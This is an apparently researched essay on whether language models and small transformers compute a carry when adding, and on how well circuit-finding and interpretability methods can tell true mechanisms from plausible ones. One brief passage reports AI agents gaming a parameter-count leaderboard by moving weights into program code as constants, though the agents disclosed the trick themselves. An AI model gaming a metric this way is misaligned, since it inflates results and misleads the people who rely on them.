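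These methods therefore identify connections that reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, but they have not found the carry. This can happen because a circuit shows which parts of the model matter and how they are connected, but not what each part computes. In MIB, an entire MLP layer can be a single node. Other studies of Llama suggest that attention heads bring the two numbers to the last token, where MLP layers combine them. A model could have this layout whether it computed a carry, added angles, or combined an estimate with the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues also had a faithful circuit for Llama3-8B, and they still had to study individual neurons to say anything about how the model adds.

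The measure is also fairly easy to satisfy. In the main experiments, the donor is a random problem, such as 42 + 29 = 71 for the original 27 + 64 = 91. To do well, a circuit has to favour 91 over 71 as strongly as the full model does. The measure doesn't include the score of 81, the answer without the carry. The benchmark also includes donors that change whether the units produce a carry, such as 21 + 60 for 27 + 64, and we would learn more about carrying from a circuit found with those.

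Very small circuits also have little influence on the distance, because it is an average over all circuit sizes from zero to 100 per cent of the connections. Circuits with less than half a per cent of the connections could fail badly without adding more than 0.005. A distance of 0.00 is therefore much stronger evidence about circuits with a tenth of the connections than about very small ones. Llama-3.1 8B has over a thousand heads and MLP layers, so a tenth is still tens of thousands of connections, too many for anyone to read an algorithm directly from a diagram of them.

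Researchers also cannot check whether these are the right connections, because that requires a network whose circuit they know, and the one in MIB performs a different task.

### Does the model need a separate carry?

Mueller and colleagues raise the possibility that the scores are low because Llama has no separate carry to find. The schoolbook method needs a carry because it finishes one column before starting the next, but a model that produces the whole answer as one token doesn't have to work in columns.

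Different methods would respond differently to a swap. Suppose again that the original problem is 17 + 25 and the donor is 30 + 47:

| What the swapped features represent | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The carry alone | 32 |
| The total of the units digits | 37 |
| The approximate size of the sum | 72 or 82 |
| The whole sum | 77 |

If the model stores the total of the units digits and uses it for both the last digit and the carry, no swap can change the carry without changing the last digit. If it combines an estimate of the sum with the last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, it has no carry. In both cases, a benchmark that counts only 32 as correct would give a low score to a method that correctly found what the model uses.

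The best evidence for this view comes from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues searched it for directions that represent the whole sum, and swaps along those directions worked well, even between plain addition and questions about months. A similar search works much less well for the carry. So looking for directions can work in this model, and the carry may be the wrong variable to look for.

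Training may also matter. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* attributes the lack of an explicit carry in large models to their training data, which never required them to carry systematically. The study's small multiplication network had to learn to carry to get its answers right. A language model's training text contains many short sums, for which an estimate and a last digit may be enough.

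Some pretrained models may still have something like a carry. The neurons in Gemma-2-9B had very nearly the expected effect, and the benchmark tested a smaller Gemma model. DAS also scored well above 25 per cent in Llama, so its directions had the predicted effect on a good share of the pairs.

### Carries that don't lie along fixed directions

The carry could also exist in a form that DAS can't isolate. DAS assumes that the same few directions represent the carry in every problem. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In three-digit addition, the directions for a digit changed with the context. Directions taken from one context failed to edit the digit in another, but rotating them to fit the new context made them work again. If the directions for the carry also change with context, a single set would work for some problems and fail for others, which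 might produce a score near 65.

Another possibility is that the model stores a continuous quantity instead of a yes or no. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a "carry potential", the total of everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the digit totals of the columns to the right, starting with the nearest, then:

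- Carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The true carry is the potential rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of the potential is slightly off, it will make mistakes mainly when the potential is close to a whole number, and those answers will be off by one. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen's errors.

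This account could explain the puzzling results for Mistral and Gemma. In 246 + 155, the potential at the hundreds is 1.01, and in 256 + 142 it is 0.98. A model with a noisy estimate of the potential would do better than chance on such problems but still make errors. That fits the scores better than what we would expect from a model that ignores the units, although nobody has tested the carry potential in those models.

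The evidence from inside Qwen is less convincing. Wen and colleagues trained probes that could read the incoming carry from the last layer, and their plots show activations arranged by carry potential. But by that layer, the model has nearly chosen its digit. That digit and the column's own total determine the carry, so the probes may be inferring it from them. They also used the decoded values to detect and correct many wrong answers, which shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it to choose the digit.

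A continuous carry wouldn't necessarily make DAS fail either. In two-digit addition, the potential is 1.2 for 17 + 25 and 0.7 for 30 + 47. Replacing 1.2 with 0.7 in the first sum would still remove the carry and give 32, as long as the model used the potential for nothing else. DAS would have difficulty if the same directions also determined the last digit.

Researchers could search with more flexible methods, but a sufficiently flexible method can find a variable that the model doesn't use. This has apparently happened with the carry. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that rotations, the kind of map DAS normally uses, failed to locate the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, while slightly more flexible linear maps seemed to succeed. They judge the resulting feature to be spurious, arguing that the map links two unrelated directions, one that happens to separate problems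 with a carry from those without and another that shifts the answer by a fixed amount. A higher benchmark score alone would therefore not show that someone had found the carry.

### Where the search looked

The methods might also have missed the carry because they were applied to the wrong part of the model. For Llama, the choice of token is probably not the problem. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* reports that, from around layer 16, three-digit addition depends almost entirely on the last token, and that attention in later layers is largely unnecessary. Mueller and colleagues searched the last token at every layer, so they should have been able to find a lasting carry signal there.

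However, they searched only the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 18 combines the two numbers. If that MLP both computes and uses the carry, the residual stream would contain the two numbers before the layer and their sum after it, with no separate carry at either point. To find the carry, researchers would then have to examine the neurons inside the MLP. The successful swap in Gemma-2-9B acted on MLP neurons in four layers at once.

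MIB's addition problems may be an even bigger obstacle. Their numbers have at most two digits, and Llama has a single token for each number and each sum, so it never has to pass a carry from one token to another. With six-digit numbers it does, because it must compute whether the last three digits produce a carry before it can write the first three. The mistakes that Baeumel and colleagues observed in Llama-3 also occur there, so six-digit problems would be a better place to look for a carry than problems like 17 + 25.

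## When is a network's mechanism known for certain?

The low score in the search for a carry in Llama could mean that the methods failed or that the model has no separate carry. In a network known to contain a carry, the same score would count against the methods. Ordinary training can't provide that certainty, because it specifies the task but not the mechanism. Researchers can instead write a mechanism into the weights or train a network to hold a specified circuit. They can also prove properties of a trained network from its weights.

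### Compiling a program into weights

RASP is a small programming language, introduced in 2021, whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise instruction computes something at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate instruction chooses which positions to read from and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler works out every value each variable can take, replaces each instruction with a ready-made attention or MLP block, and assigns the blocks to layers. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so a researcher can check exactly where a probe should find that variable. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Of the compiled network's 14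 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction.

One could build an adder in the same spirit:

1. **Pair the digits.** At each digit of the second number, an attention head fetches the first number's digit in the same column. In "555+448=", that digit is always four tokens back. An MLP then looks up the digit sum and carry status in a table of 100 pairs.
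2. **Find the carry.** At the position that writes column n, a head in the next layer reads the status of the nearest lower column that doesn't sum to 9. If there is none, it reads "no" from the plus sign. A second head fetches the digit sum of column n, which is 0 for the leading digit.
3. **Add.** An MLP looks up (digit sum + carry) mod 10. The digit sum leaves out any tens, so it runs only from 0 to 9, and with a carry of 0 or 1 the table has 10 × 2 = 20 entries.

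The head that finds the carry into column n needs very low attention scores for columns that sum to 9 and for columns at or above n. Among the remaining columns, the score should rise with each step closer to n. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a lead of 10 gives the nearest suitable column about 22,000 times the weight of the next one. For the hundreds digit of 555 + 448, the head skips the tens, which sum to 9, and reads "yes" from the units, which produce a carry. The MLP then turns 9 + 1 into 0.

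*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives addition programs in RASP-L, a more restricted version of RASP. The program for the usual digit order also looks for the end of a chain of carries. For contrast, the paper includes an ordinary Python program that is meant to add correctly but ignores the incoming carry when it decides whether a column produces one. It turns 0555 + 0445 into 0900. A network compiled from that method would add incorrectly even though its mechanism would be known for certain.

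### The smallest adders

Others have set the weights by hand. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry needs at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 random problems, and the test adds ten edge cases, including the longest carries. It began when Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest network they could. Later entries are far smaller:

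| Network | How the weights were set | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first attempt | Training | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's first attempt | Training | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder* | Training | 57 | 100% |
| *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* | By hand | 36 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-coded entry, April 2026 | By hand | 10 | 100% |
| Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine* | Design by AI agents | 5 | 100% |

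The 36-parameter network adds without carrying. One attention head's weights shrink tenfold with each token, so the network can give every digit its place value. The second layer combines all the digits into one number and subtracts the part of the answer already written. To choose the next digit, the network adds a half to each candidate from 0 to 9, multiplies by the current place value, and picks the candidate whose result is closest to what remains.

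For the thousands digit of 555 + 448 = 1003, the candidates 0 and 1 correspond to 500 and 1500. The distances from 1003 are 503 and 497, so the network outputs 1. If the sum were 999, the distances would be 499 and 501, and it would output 0. Handling a long carry cascade therefore depends on numerical precision, much as in the "carry potential" that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen. With ten-digit numbers, 32-bit arithmetic is too coarse, and the network needs 64-bit arithmetic.

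This network and the adder sketched above should give the same answers, but only the sketched adder has a separate carry. Together they would be a good test of the methods used to search Llama, since a method that identified the same carry variable in both would be wrong about this network.

The designer of the 36-parameter network doubts that training could find its method, so we can learn little from it about what trained networks do. Zarechnev's network learned from random starting weights, but its mechanism is less clear, even with only 57 parameters. Zarechnev describes two different mechanisms. He first argues that the network must work out carries from the digits of the question because it can't use earlier digits of the answer. But the network writes the units first, so the lower digits of the answer are available when it needs them. Later, he describes the network as passing the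 carry along through the digits it has written. Both mechanisms could produce a perfect test score, so the score doesn't show which one the network uses.

The smallest sizes also depend on what counts as a parameter. Ganesan's agents reached "one" parameter within minutes by moving four weights into the program code as constants, a loophole the agents themselves pointed out. Counting those constants as weights brought the total back to five.

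It matters more whether the network does all the arithmetic. The blog post *pen is mightier than the gpu* (2026) describes a network for two-digit sums, with two attention layers set by hand. For 17 + 25, its last vector contains 12 for the units and 3 for the tens, and ordinary Python code then carries the 1 to get 42. We know how this network pairs the digits, but it has no mechanism for carrying. AdderBoard's rules exclude such entries.

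### Training a network to hold a circuit

Hand-built weights look nothing like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore use training to put a known circuit into a more natural network. They start with a circuit, usually from a program compiled with Tracr, and assign each of its parts to a component of a new transformer. They then train the transformer to meet three conditions:

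- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- When an assigned component receives its activation from another input, the output changes as the circuit predicts.
- When any other component receives its activation from another input, the output stays the same.

Suppose someone trained an adder this way and assigned the carry from the units to one attention head. Copying that head's activation from 36 + 51 into 36 + 59 should remove the carry and change the answer from 95 to 85. Doing the same with an unassigned head should leave the answer unchanged.

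Gupta and colleagues added the last condition to an earlier method, interchange intervention training. Without it, the assigned components behaved correctly, but other components also affected the answer. The 16 networks in their main evaluation, which were trained with the added condition, passed both kinds of swap test every time on held-out data. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

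The circuits are less certain under other interventions. Replacing unassigned components with their average activations had no effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) did. This can happen because the training allows an unassigned component to make a constant contribution that the rest of the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

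### How well do methods find the known circuit?

Mueller and colleagues trained one such network for MIB. Its task is to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gave something to. The right answer is "Mary". The researchers know which connections belong to the circuit, although the task isn't addition.

Each method ranks the connections by importance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing should score about 0.5.

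| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 |
| Similarity between components' activations, with no intervention | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

Attribution methods only estimate the effect of patching each connection, so it's odd that exact patching, which measures the effect directly, does so much worse. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because the exact method is slow. They also point out that it patches one connection at a time, so its measurements may not predict the effect of removing several together.

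Neither explanation seems sufficient. Attribution methods also treat connections one at a time. Too few examples would add noise, which should pull the score towards 0.5, but 0.28 is well below that. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the exact method seems to have picked up something real about the circuit but ranked the connections backwards. This could happen if patching many of the true connections raised the measured performance instead of lowering it, and the ranking put those connections last.

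Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that direct measurement can work well. ACDC, which uses interventions to decide which connections to keep, was among the best methods on their 16 main networks. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two methods.

The scores in MIB come from a single network, and the random rankings averaged 0.44 over three attempts, when the expected score was 0.5. The gap between 0.81 and 0.44 is probably real, but the order of the methods that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 may be due to chance.

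### Proving something about a trained network

Researchers can sometimes prove facts about a trained network from its weights, and the simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. For addition mod 113, that takes only 12,769 runs. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and testing them all would take over 3,000 years at a billion pairs per second. Exhaustive testing would establish the network's exact accuracy but not how it adds.

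In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs of the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. Roughly, such a network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof based on this explanation must show from the weights that larger numbers get enough extra attention, and that copying the largest one outweighs any interference from the others. Much of this involves comparing pairs of numbers, which takes far fewer steps than trying every possible list.

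Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all inputs, using networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave tighter bounds.

A short proof has to replace many individual checks with a general statement about the weights. The proof fails if that statement is false. If it is only roughly true, the proof has to use a worst-case bound for whatever the statement leaves out, which makes the overall bound looser. Gross and colleagues found that these small unexplained parts add up and are a major obstacle to short proofs with tight bounds.

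A short proof with a tight bound is therefore good evidence that an explanation describes a real regularity in the network, but it doesn't show that the explanation is the only one. If nobody can find a short proof, the network may still have a simple mechanism that researchers haven't recognised.

MLPs are especially difficult to handle this way, because each neuron's output depends on whether its input is positive. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tackled this in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, using networks that add by the Pizza method. Consider the neurons for one frequency w, and give each neuron a phase φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the neuron's input is cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Its effect on the score of answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their total contribution would be an integral over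 one full turn:

- ∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is highest for the correct answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it estimates the area under the curve using one rectangle per neuron. The error in this estimate depends on how the phases are spaced and how closely the neurons follow the formula.

So one can bound the difference between the MLP and the formula by examining each neuron once, without running every pair of inputs through the layer. The computation required grows linearly with the number of parameters. *Compact Proofs* instead bounds the whole network's accuracy.

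A similar proof for ordinary addition would have to cover carry cascades of every length, including those too rare to appear in random tests. It would be a much stronger guarantee than 10,010 correct answers.

### Are built circuits too clean?

One objection to built circuits is that they're too easy to find. Most weights and activations in a network compiled with Tracr are zero, and no two variables share a direction. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a second network to reconstruct the original program from such weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same thing as the originals. It had learned from other Tracr networks, so it wouldn't necessarily work on networks whose weights come from training.

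One reply is that an easy test is still useful. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a "minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on their small networks won't be reliable on large language models. This is mostly reasonable, but a built network can be difficult in ways that a natural one isn't. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test. This may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, so a method that fails the test may still work elsewhere.

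Researchers can also make the circuits more realistic, though this can change the mechanism. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions. It still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each token's destination as a single number instead of using a separate slot for each possible destination, so the program no longer described the network exactly. Gupta and colleagues' method guards against this better by testing the assigned components throughout training. Their networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, and the networks also respond more like ordinary ones when researchers remove the components that ACDC rejects. Researchers still use both kinds of network, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

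Some trained networks may also have simpler mechanisms than the objection assumes. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a short part that was sufficient for the task. They often recovered simple programs from networks that generalized to inputs longer than those in training. But these networks were small and trained on algorithmic and formal language tasks, and a program sufficient for a task may leave out some of what the network does.

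Trained adders also have redundancy that a simple built circuit lacks. In one of Quirke and colleagues' networks, three heads delivered the same borrow, and patching any one of them had almost no effect. One could give the adder sketched above several heads that deliver the same carry, then check whether an interpretability method finds them all.

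## Which tests tell a true account of a circuit from a plausible one?

Nobody knows the mechanism of an ordinary trained network in advance, so researchers can't check a proposed circuit against a known answer. They have to derive predictions from the proposal and look for one that fails. Each kind of test can reveal only some mistakes.

### Keeping only the circuit

If a circuit carries out a task by itself, the network should still do the task after researchers disable everything else. Quirke and colleagues ran this sufficiency test on one of their two-layer networks for five-digit addition. The network has 152 nodes (six attention heads and two MLPs at each of 19 token positions), and they kept only the 48 marked as useful on their map.

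The result depended on what replaced the outputs of the 104 nodes outside the 48-node circuit. Replacing each node's output with its average over many problems left the network with 94 per cent of its original accuracy, while using the node's output on a different problem (resample ablation) left it with 62 per cent. When random sets of 48 nodes were kept instead of the circuit, accuracy fell to zero with either replacement.

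Resampling is harsher because an output from another problem contains wrong information, such as a carry that isn't due, while an average contains almost no information about the two numbers. If the 104 nodes had no influence on the answer, neither replacement would change it, so the drop to 62 per cent suggests that some of them do affect it, perhaps as backups for nodes on the map.

The comparison with random sets shows only that the map is far better than chance. Suppose the network needs ten particular nodes. A random choice of 48 would include all ten only about once in 200,000 tries, so random sets would almost always fail even if many quite different sets of 48 worked.

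The test also can't show what the nodes compute, so it can't decide between carry statuses and a comparison of two-digit sums with 100.

### Two heads that deliver the same carry

The test was most useful when the map failed it. Quirke and colleagues repeated it on two mixed networks, each of which can add and subtract. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained when they kept only the nodes on the map and replaced the rest with averages.

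| Network | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| Eight digits | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The maps for subtraction were clearly incomplete because Quirke and colleagues built them by ablating one node at a time, which overlooks nodes that back each other up.

Here is a simple case. Heads A and B both output 1 if the units column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. A later MLP adds 1 to the tens digit if the two outputs total at least 1. For 36 + 59:

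| Heads removed | Output of A | Output of B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 95 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 95 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time leaves both out of the proposed circuit. The sufficiency test then removes both heads, and the model no longer carries.

In the six-digit mixed network, three heads share the delivery of a borrow in this way. Testing every group in advance soon becomes impractical, since even the five-digit adder's 152 nodes form 11,476 pairs and 573,800 groups of three. Quirke and colleagues used the failures to narrow the search. The damaged network still got the sign of every answer right and went wrong only on certain digits, so they examined the last-layer heads at the positions that write those digits. Restoring about ten nodes brought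 subtraction back to at least 94 per cent of its original accuracy. Restoring ten random nodes instead made little difference, and it took about 80 to get a clear improvement.

They chose the ten nodes after seeing which digits failed, so some of the improvement in the score was to be expected. The earlier swaps are more independent evidence because they changed the borrow through the whole group of heads, and the digit changed with it. All these results come from one network of each kind.

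### Reproducing the wrong answers

A circuit should also explain a network's mistakes. If a network answers 85 for 36 + 59, a circuit that answers 95 gets the sum right but doesn't explain the network's answer.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits agree with the full model, separately for problems the model gets right and problems it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, a circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer. Their most detailed results are for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply "Mary". The model gets just under 1 per cent of them wrong.

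They tested one circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand and three found by automatic methods. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with averages, these circuits reproduced 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. The hand-made circuit had an excellent-looking faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the errors.

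Circuits may reproduce fewer errors than correct answers because errors are usually close calls that any disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close. In one test of Llama-3.1 8B on science questions, this removed the gap. The circuit reproduced 54.9 per cent of the errors and 80.0 per cent of all correct answers, but only 46.7 per cent of the equally close correct answers. For the sentences about two people, the gap remained. The hand-made circuit reproduced 94.9 per cent of the close correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors, so it must leave out something that matters for the errors in particular.

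Zhang and colleagues looked for the missing part by adding attention heads at particular token positions. With 63 of these head-position pairs added, the circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors in a new set of sentences, up from 14.2 per cent, while its agreement with correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. A circuit can also reproduce more errors simply by being wrong more often. But when they added a constant bias towards the wrong name to the original circuit, with the same loss of correct answers, it reproduced only 20.4 per cent of the errors.

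Part of the missing influence came from the object being given, which is irrelevant to who receives it and so wouldn't belong in an account of how the model finds the right name. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. When the researchers replaced the larger circuit's information about the object, such as a bone, with information about a snack, the circuit gave the correct name in 107 of those cases.

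There is less evidence about arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because the public test set contained only seven errors. They tested subtraction in Llama-3.1 8B, which got 56 of 1,000 problems wrong. By the benchmark's usual measure, the circuits were almost perfect, with an average distance of 0.0036 from the full model. But that measure compares only the correct answer with the donor's, so it can't show whether the circuits reproduce the errors. The 56 errors are also too few for precise estimates, and only 20 had an equally close correct answer for comparison.

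Arithmetic would be a good subject for this test because, with answers from 0 to 99, a circuit is much less likely to match the model's wrong answer by luck than when there are only two names to choose from. With two names, a circuit and a model that are both wrong must give the same answer. But the best small adders make hardly any errors. One could study them earlier in training, when they make more, but they might then be using a different method.

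### One task, more than one mechanism

A single score for a set of problems can also hide differences between the problems. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) question the usual assumption that a model has one circuit for each task that people define.

They began by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition. In the other, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the object in a particular box. They used a standard method to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with the 5 per cent of connections that seemed most important, and measured their faithfulness on both tasks:

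| Problems used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model apparently handles the tasks in different ways. Yet the mixed problems produced a single circuit that works for both. It shares 15 per cent of its connections with the addition circuit only, 55 per cent with the box circuit only, 28 per cent with both and 2 per cent with neither. Someone who didn't know the problems were mixed would have a faithful circuit and might spend a long time looking for a single algorithm behind it.

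The same thing could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made several variants of four tasks by changing their complexity, wording or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

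Addition gave only weak evidence for separate mechanisms. There were only five pairs of circuits, all in Llama. In three pairs, each circuit also worked on the other's task, and in the other two, only one did. For example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two didn't work for sums of three. Two separate mechanisms could produce this result, but so could one mechanism with an extra step for the third number.

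Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the problems before looking for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes to each answer, group problems with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each group. To check whether the groups mean anything, they also split the problems at random. Of the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the method found circuits that clearly covered different variants in four, and random splits did so in two. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random splits. Researchers therefore still have to test the groups it suggests.

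Researchers can sort addition problems by where the carries come from and score a proposed circuit on each group. This matters in Quirke and colleagues' mixed networks, where a carry's route to an answer digit depends partly on how many columns it crosses. A circuit could have an excellent average score and still lack the route for carries that cross many columns.

### Many explanations of one small network

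Even when a network uses one mechanism throughout, more than one account of it may pass the tests. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied had 85 perfect circuits, each with hundreds of possible interpretations. This is easier to believe once one sees how many ways there are to compute XOR. Two of them are:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. A network of this depth could follow any of 56 such formulas built from AND, OR and NOT. Méloux and colleagues searched their network for just two of them and found 159 places where the activations matched the steps of one or the other, even when the researchers changed those activations.

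They didn't count trivial differences, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. They also trained many more networks. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation.

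Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity was not enough to identify a single explanation. They also doubt that having one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account.

They trained one larger network to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. Its last few layers were only three neurons wide, and these alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. This suggests the problem persists in larger networks, although the part they could search was again tiny.

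Fewer explanations may fit an adder than an XOR network. XOR has only four possible inputs to check an explanation against. An explanation of an adder has to fit 100 pairs of digits in every column, with and without an incoming carry, and carry cascades of many lengths. But nobody can list every possible explanation of even a small adder, so we don't know how many would fit.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

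To find an algorithm in a network, researchers need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, which had limited success finding the carry in Llama, uses a rotation as its map. If a network stores the carry in a more complicated form, a rotation will miss it, so researchers may want a more flexible map.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. Two of these assumptions are that each problem produces a different activation vector, and that for every possible answer, some vector makes the network give it.

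To see roughly why this is enough, suppose that we want to replace the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, which should give 32. An unrestricted map can use the activation vectors just to identify the two problems. It can already contain the answer that the algorithm would give after the swap, and supply a vector that makes the network output 32, so all the arithmetic is in the map.

This also happens in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues took untrained language models and trained a flexible map, itself a neural network, to find an algorithm for the sentences about two people. The models couldn't do the task, but the swaps gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time. These were new sentences, so an ordinary test on held-out data didn't expose the problem. The swaps mostly failed when the sentences used names that the map had never seen. In a model with 410 million parameters,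 linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

That seems to favour linear maps, but they can also mislead, as with the spurious carry in Llama. Sutter and colleagues imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing in the model reads this neuron, but a map can still combine it with the direction that determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are", making it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb.

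The same trick can produce a spurious carry. Suppose that the first entry of an activation vector is 1 if the units produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is 0 in both of our problems, and lowering it to −1 would make the answer ten smaller. The vectors are then (1, 0) for 17 + 25 and (−1, 0) for 30 + 47. If the search chooses the direction halfway between the two entries, the swap gives:

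- (1, 0) + ½ × (−2 + 0) × (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The swap changes the answer from 42 to 32, as it should if the network used a carry. But this happens only because the swap makes a normally unused signal change a different part of the vector.

Ablating the first entry wouldn't change the answer, which would suggest that the model doesn't use it. But ablating a head that has a backup doesn't change the answer either. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to ablate components in groups. Once the backup is gone, removing the head changes the answer, whereas removing an unused signal never does.

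### When is a carry really there?

Philosophers have long known a version of this problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects it to "triviality arguments", which conclude that if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The usual response is to place more requirements on the mapping, including that it gets cause and effect right. The paper uses a small system of logic gates to show that this still leaves some freedom, because the same system can be described with different sets of variables.

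Suppose that a network adds 17 and 25 by estimating the whole sum, without using a carry. At some layer, it stores the sum of the tens digits, 1 + 2 = 3, and the tens digit of the answer, 4. Subtracting 3 from 4 gives the carry, 1. We could therefore describe the pair (3, 4) as (3, 1), a digit sum and a carry, without losing any information.

A swap would support the new description. If we replace the carry of 1 with the carry of 0 from 30 + 47 and translate (3, 0) back, the final digit becomes 3 and the network answers 32. This relabelling is linear, although it isn't a rotation. Matched donors wouldn't help us distinguish the two descriptions either, because swapping in a carry of 1 from another problem would leave the answer at 42 under both.

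Looking at an earlier layer would help, because a network that uses a carry to work out the final digit must have the carry first. In the estimating network, the "carry" would appear only once the final digit was available to subtract from.

### Random networks that can add

Another safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the method finds a carry there too, finding one in the trained network is little evidence for the proposed circuit. But "untrained" needs a careful definition, because a network can add even when most of its weights are random.

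In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) gave two-layer transformers random weights and trained only the embedding and unembedding steps, leaving the attention heads and MLPs unchanged. The networks had to add ten-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order, or add two numbers mod 199. The table gives the median accuracy over ten attempts. Width is the number of entries in each position's vector.

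| Network | Width | Ten-digit addition | Addition mod 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads and MLPs | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |
| Fully trained | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |
| Random heads and MLPs | 16 | 26.6% | 1.3% |
| Fully trained | 16 | 67.5% | 97.2% |

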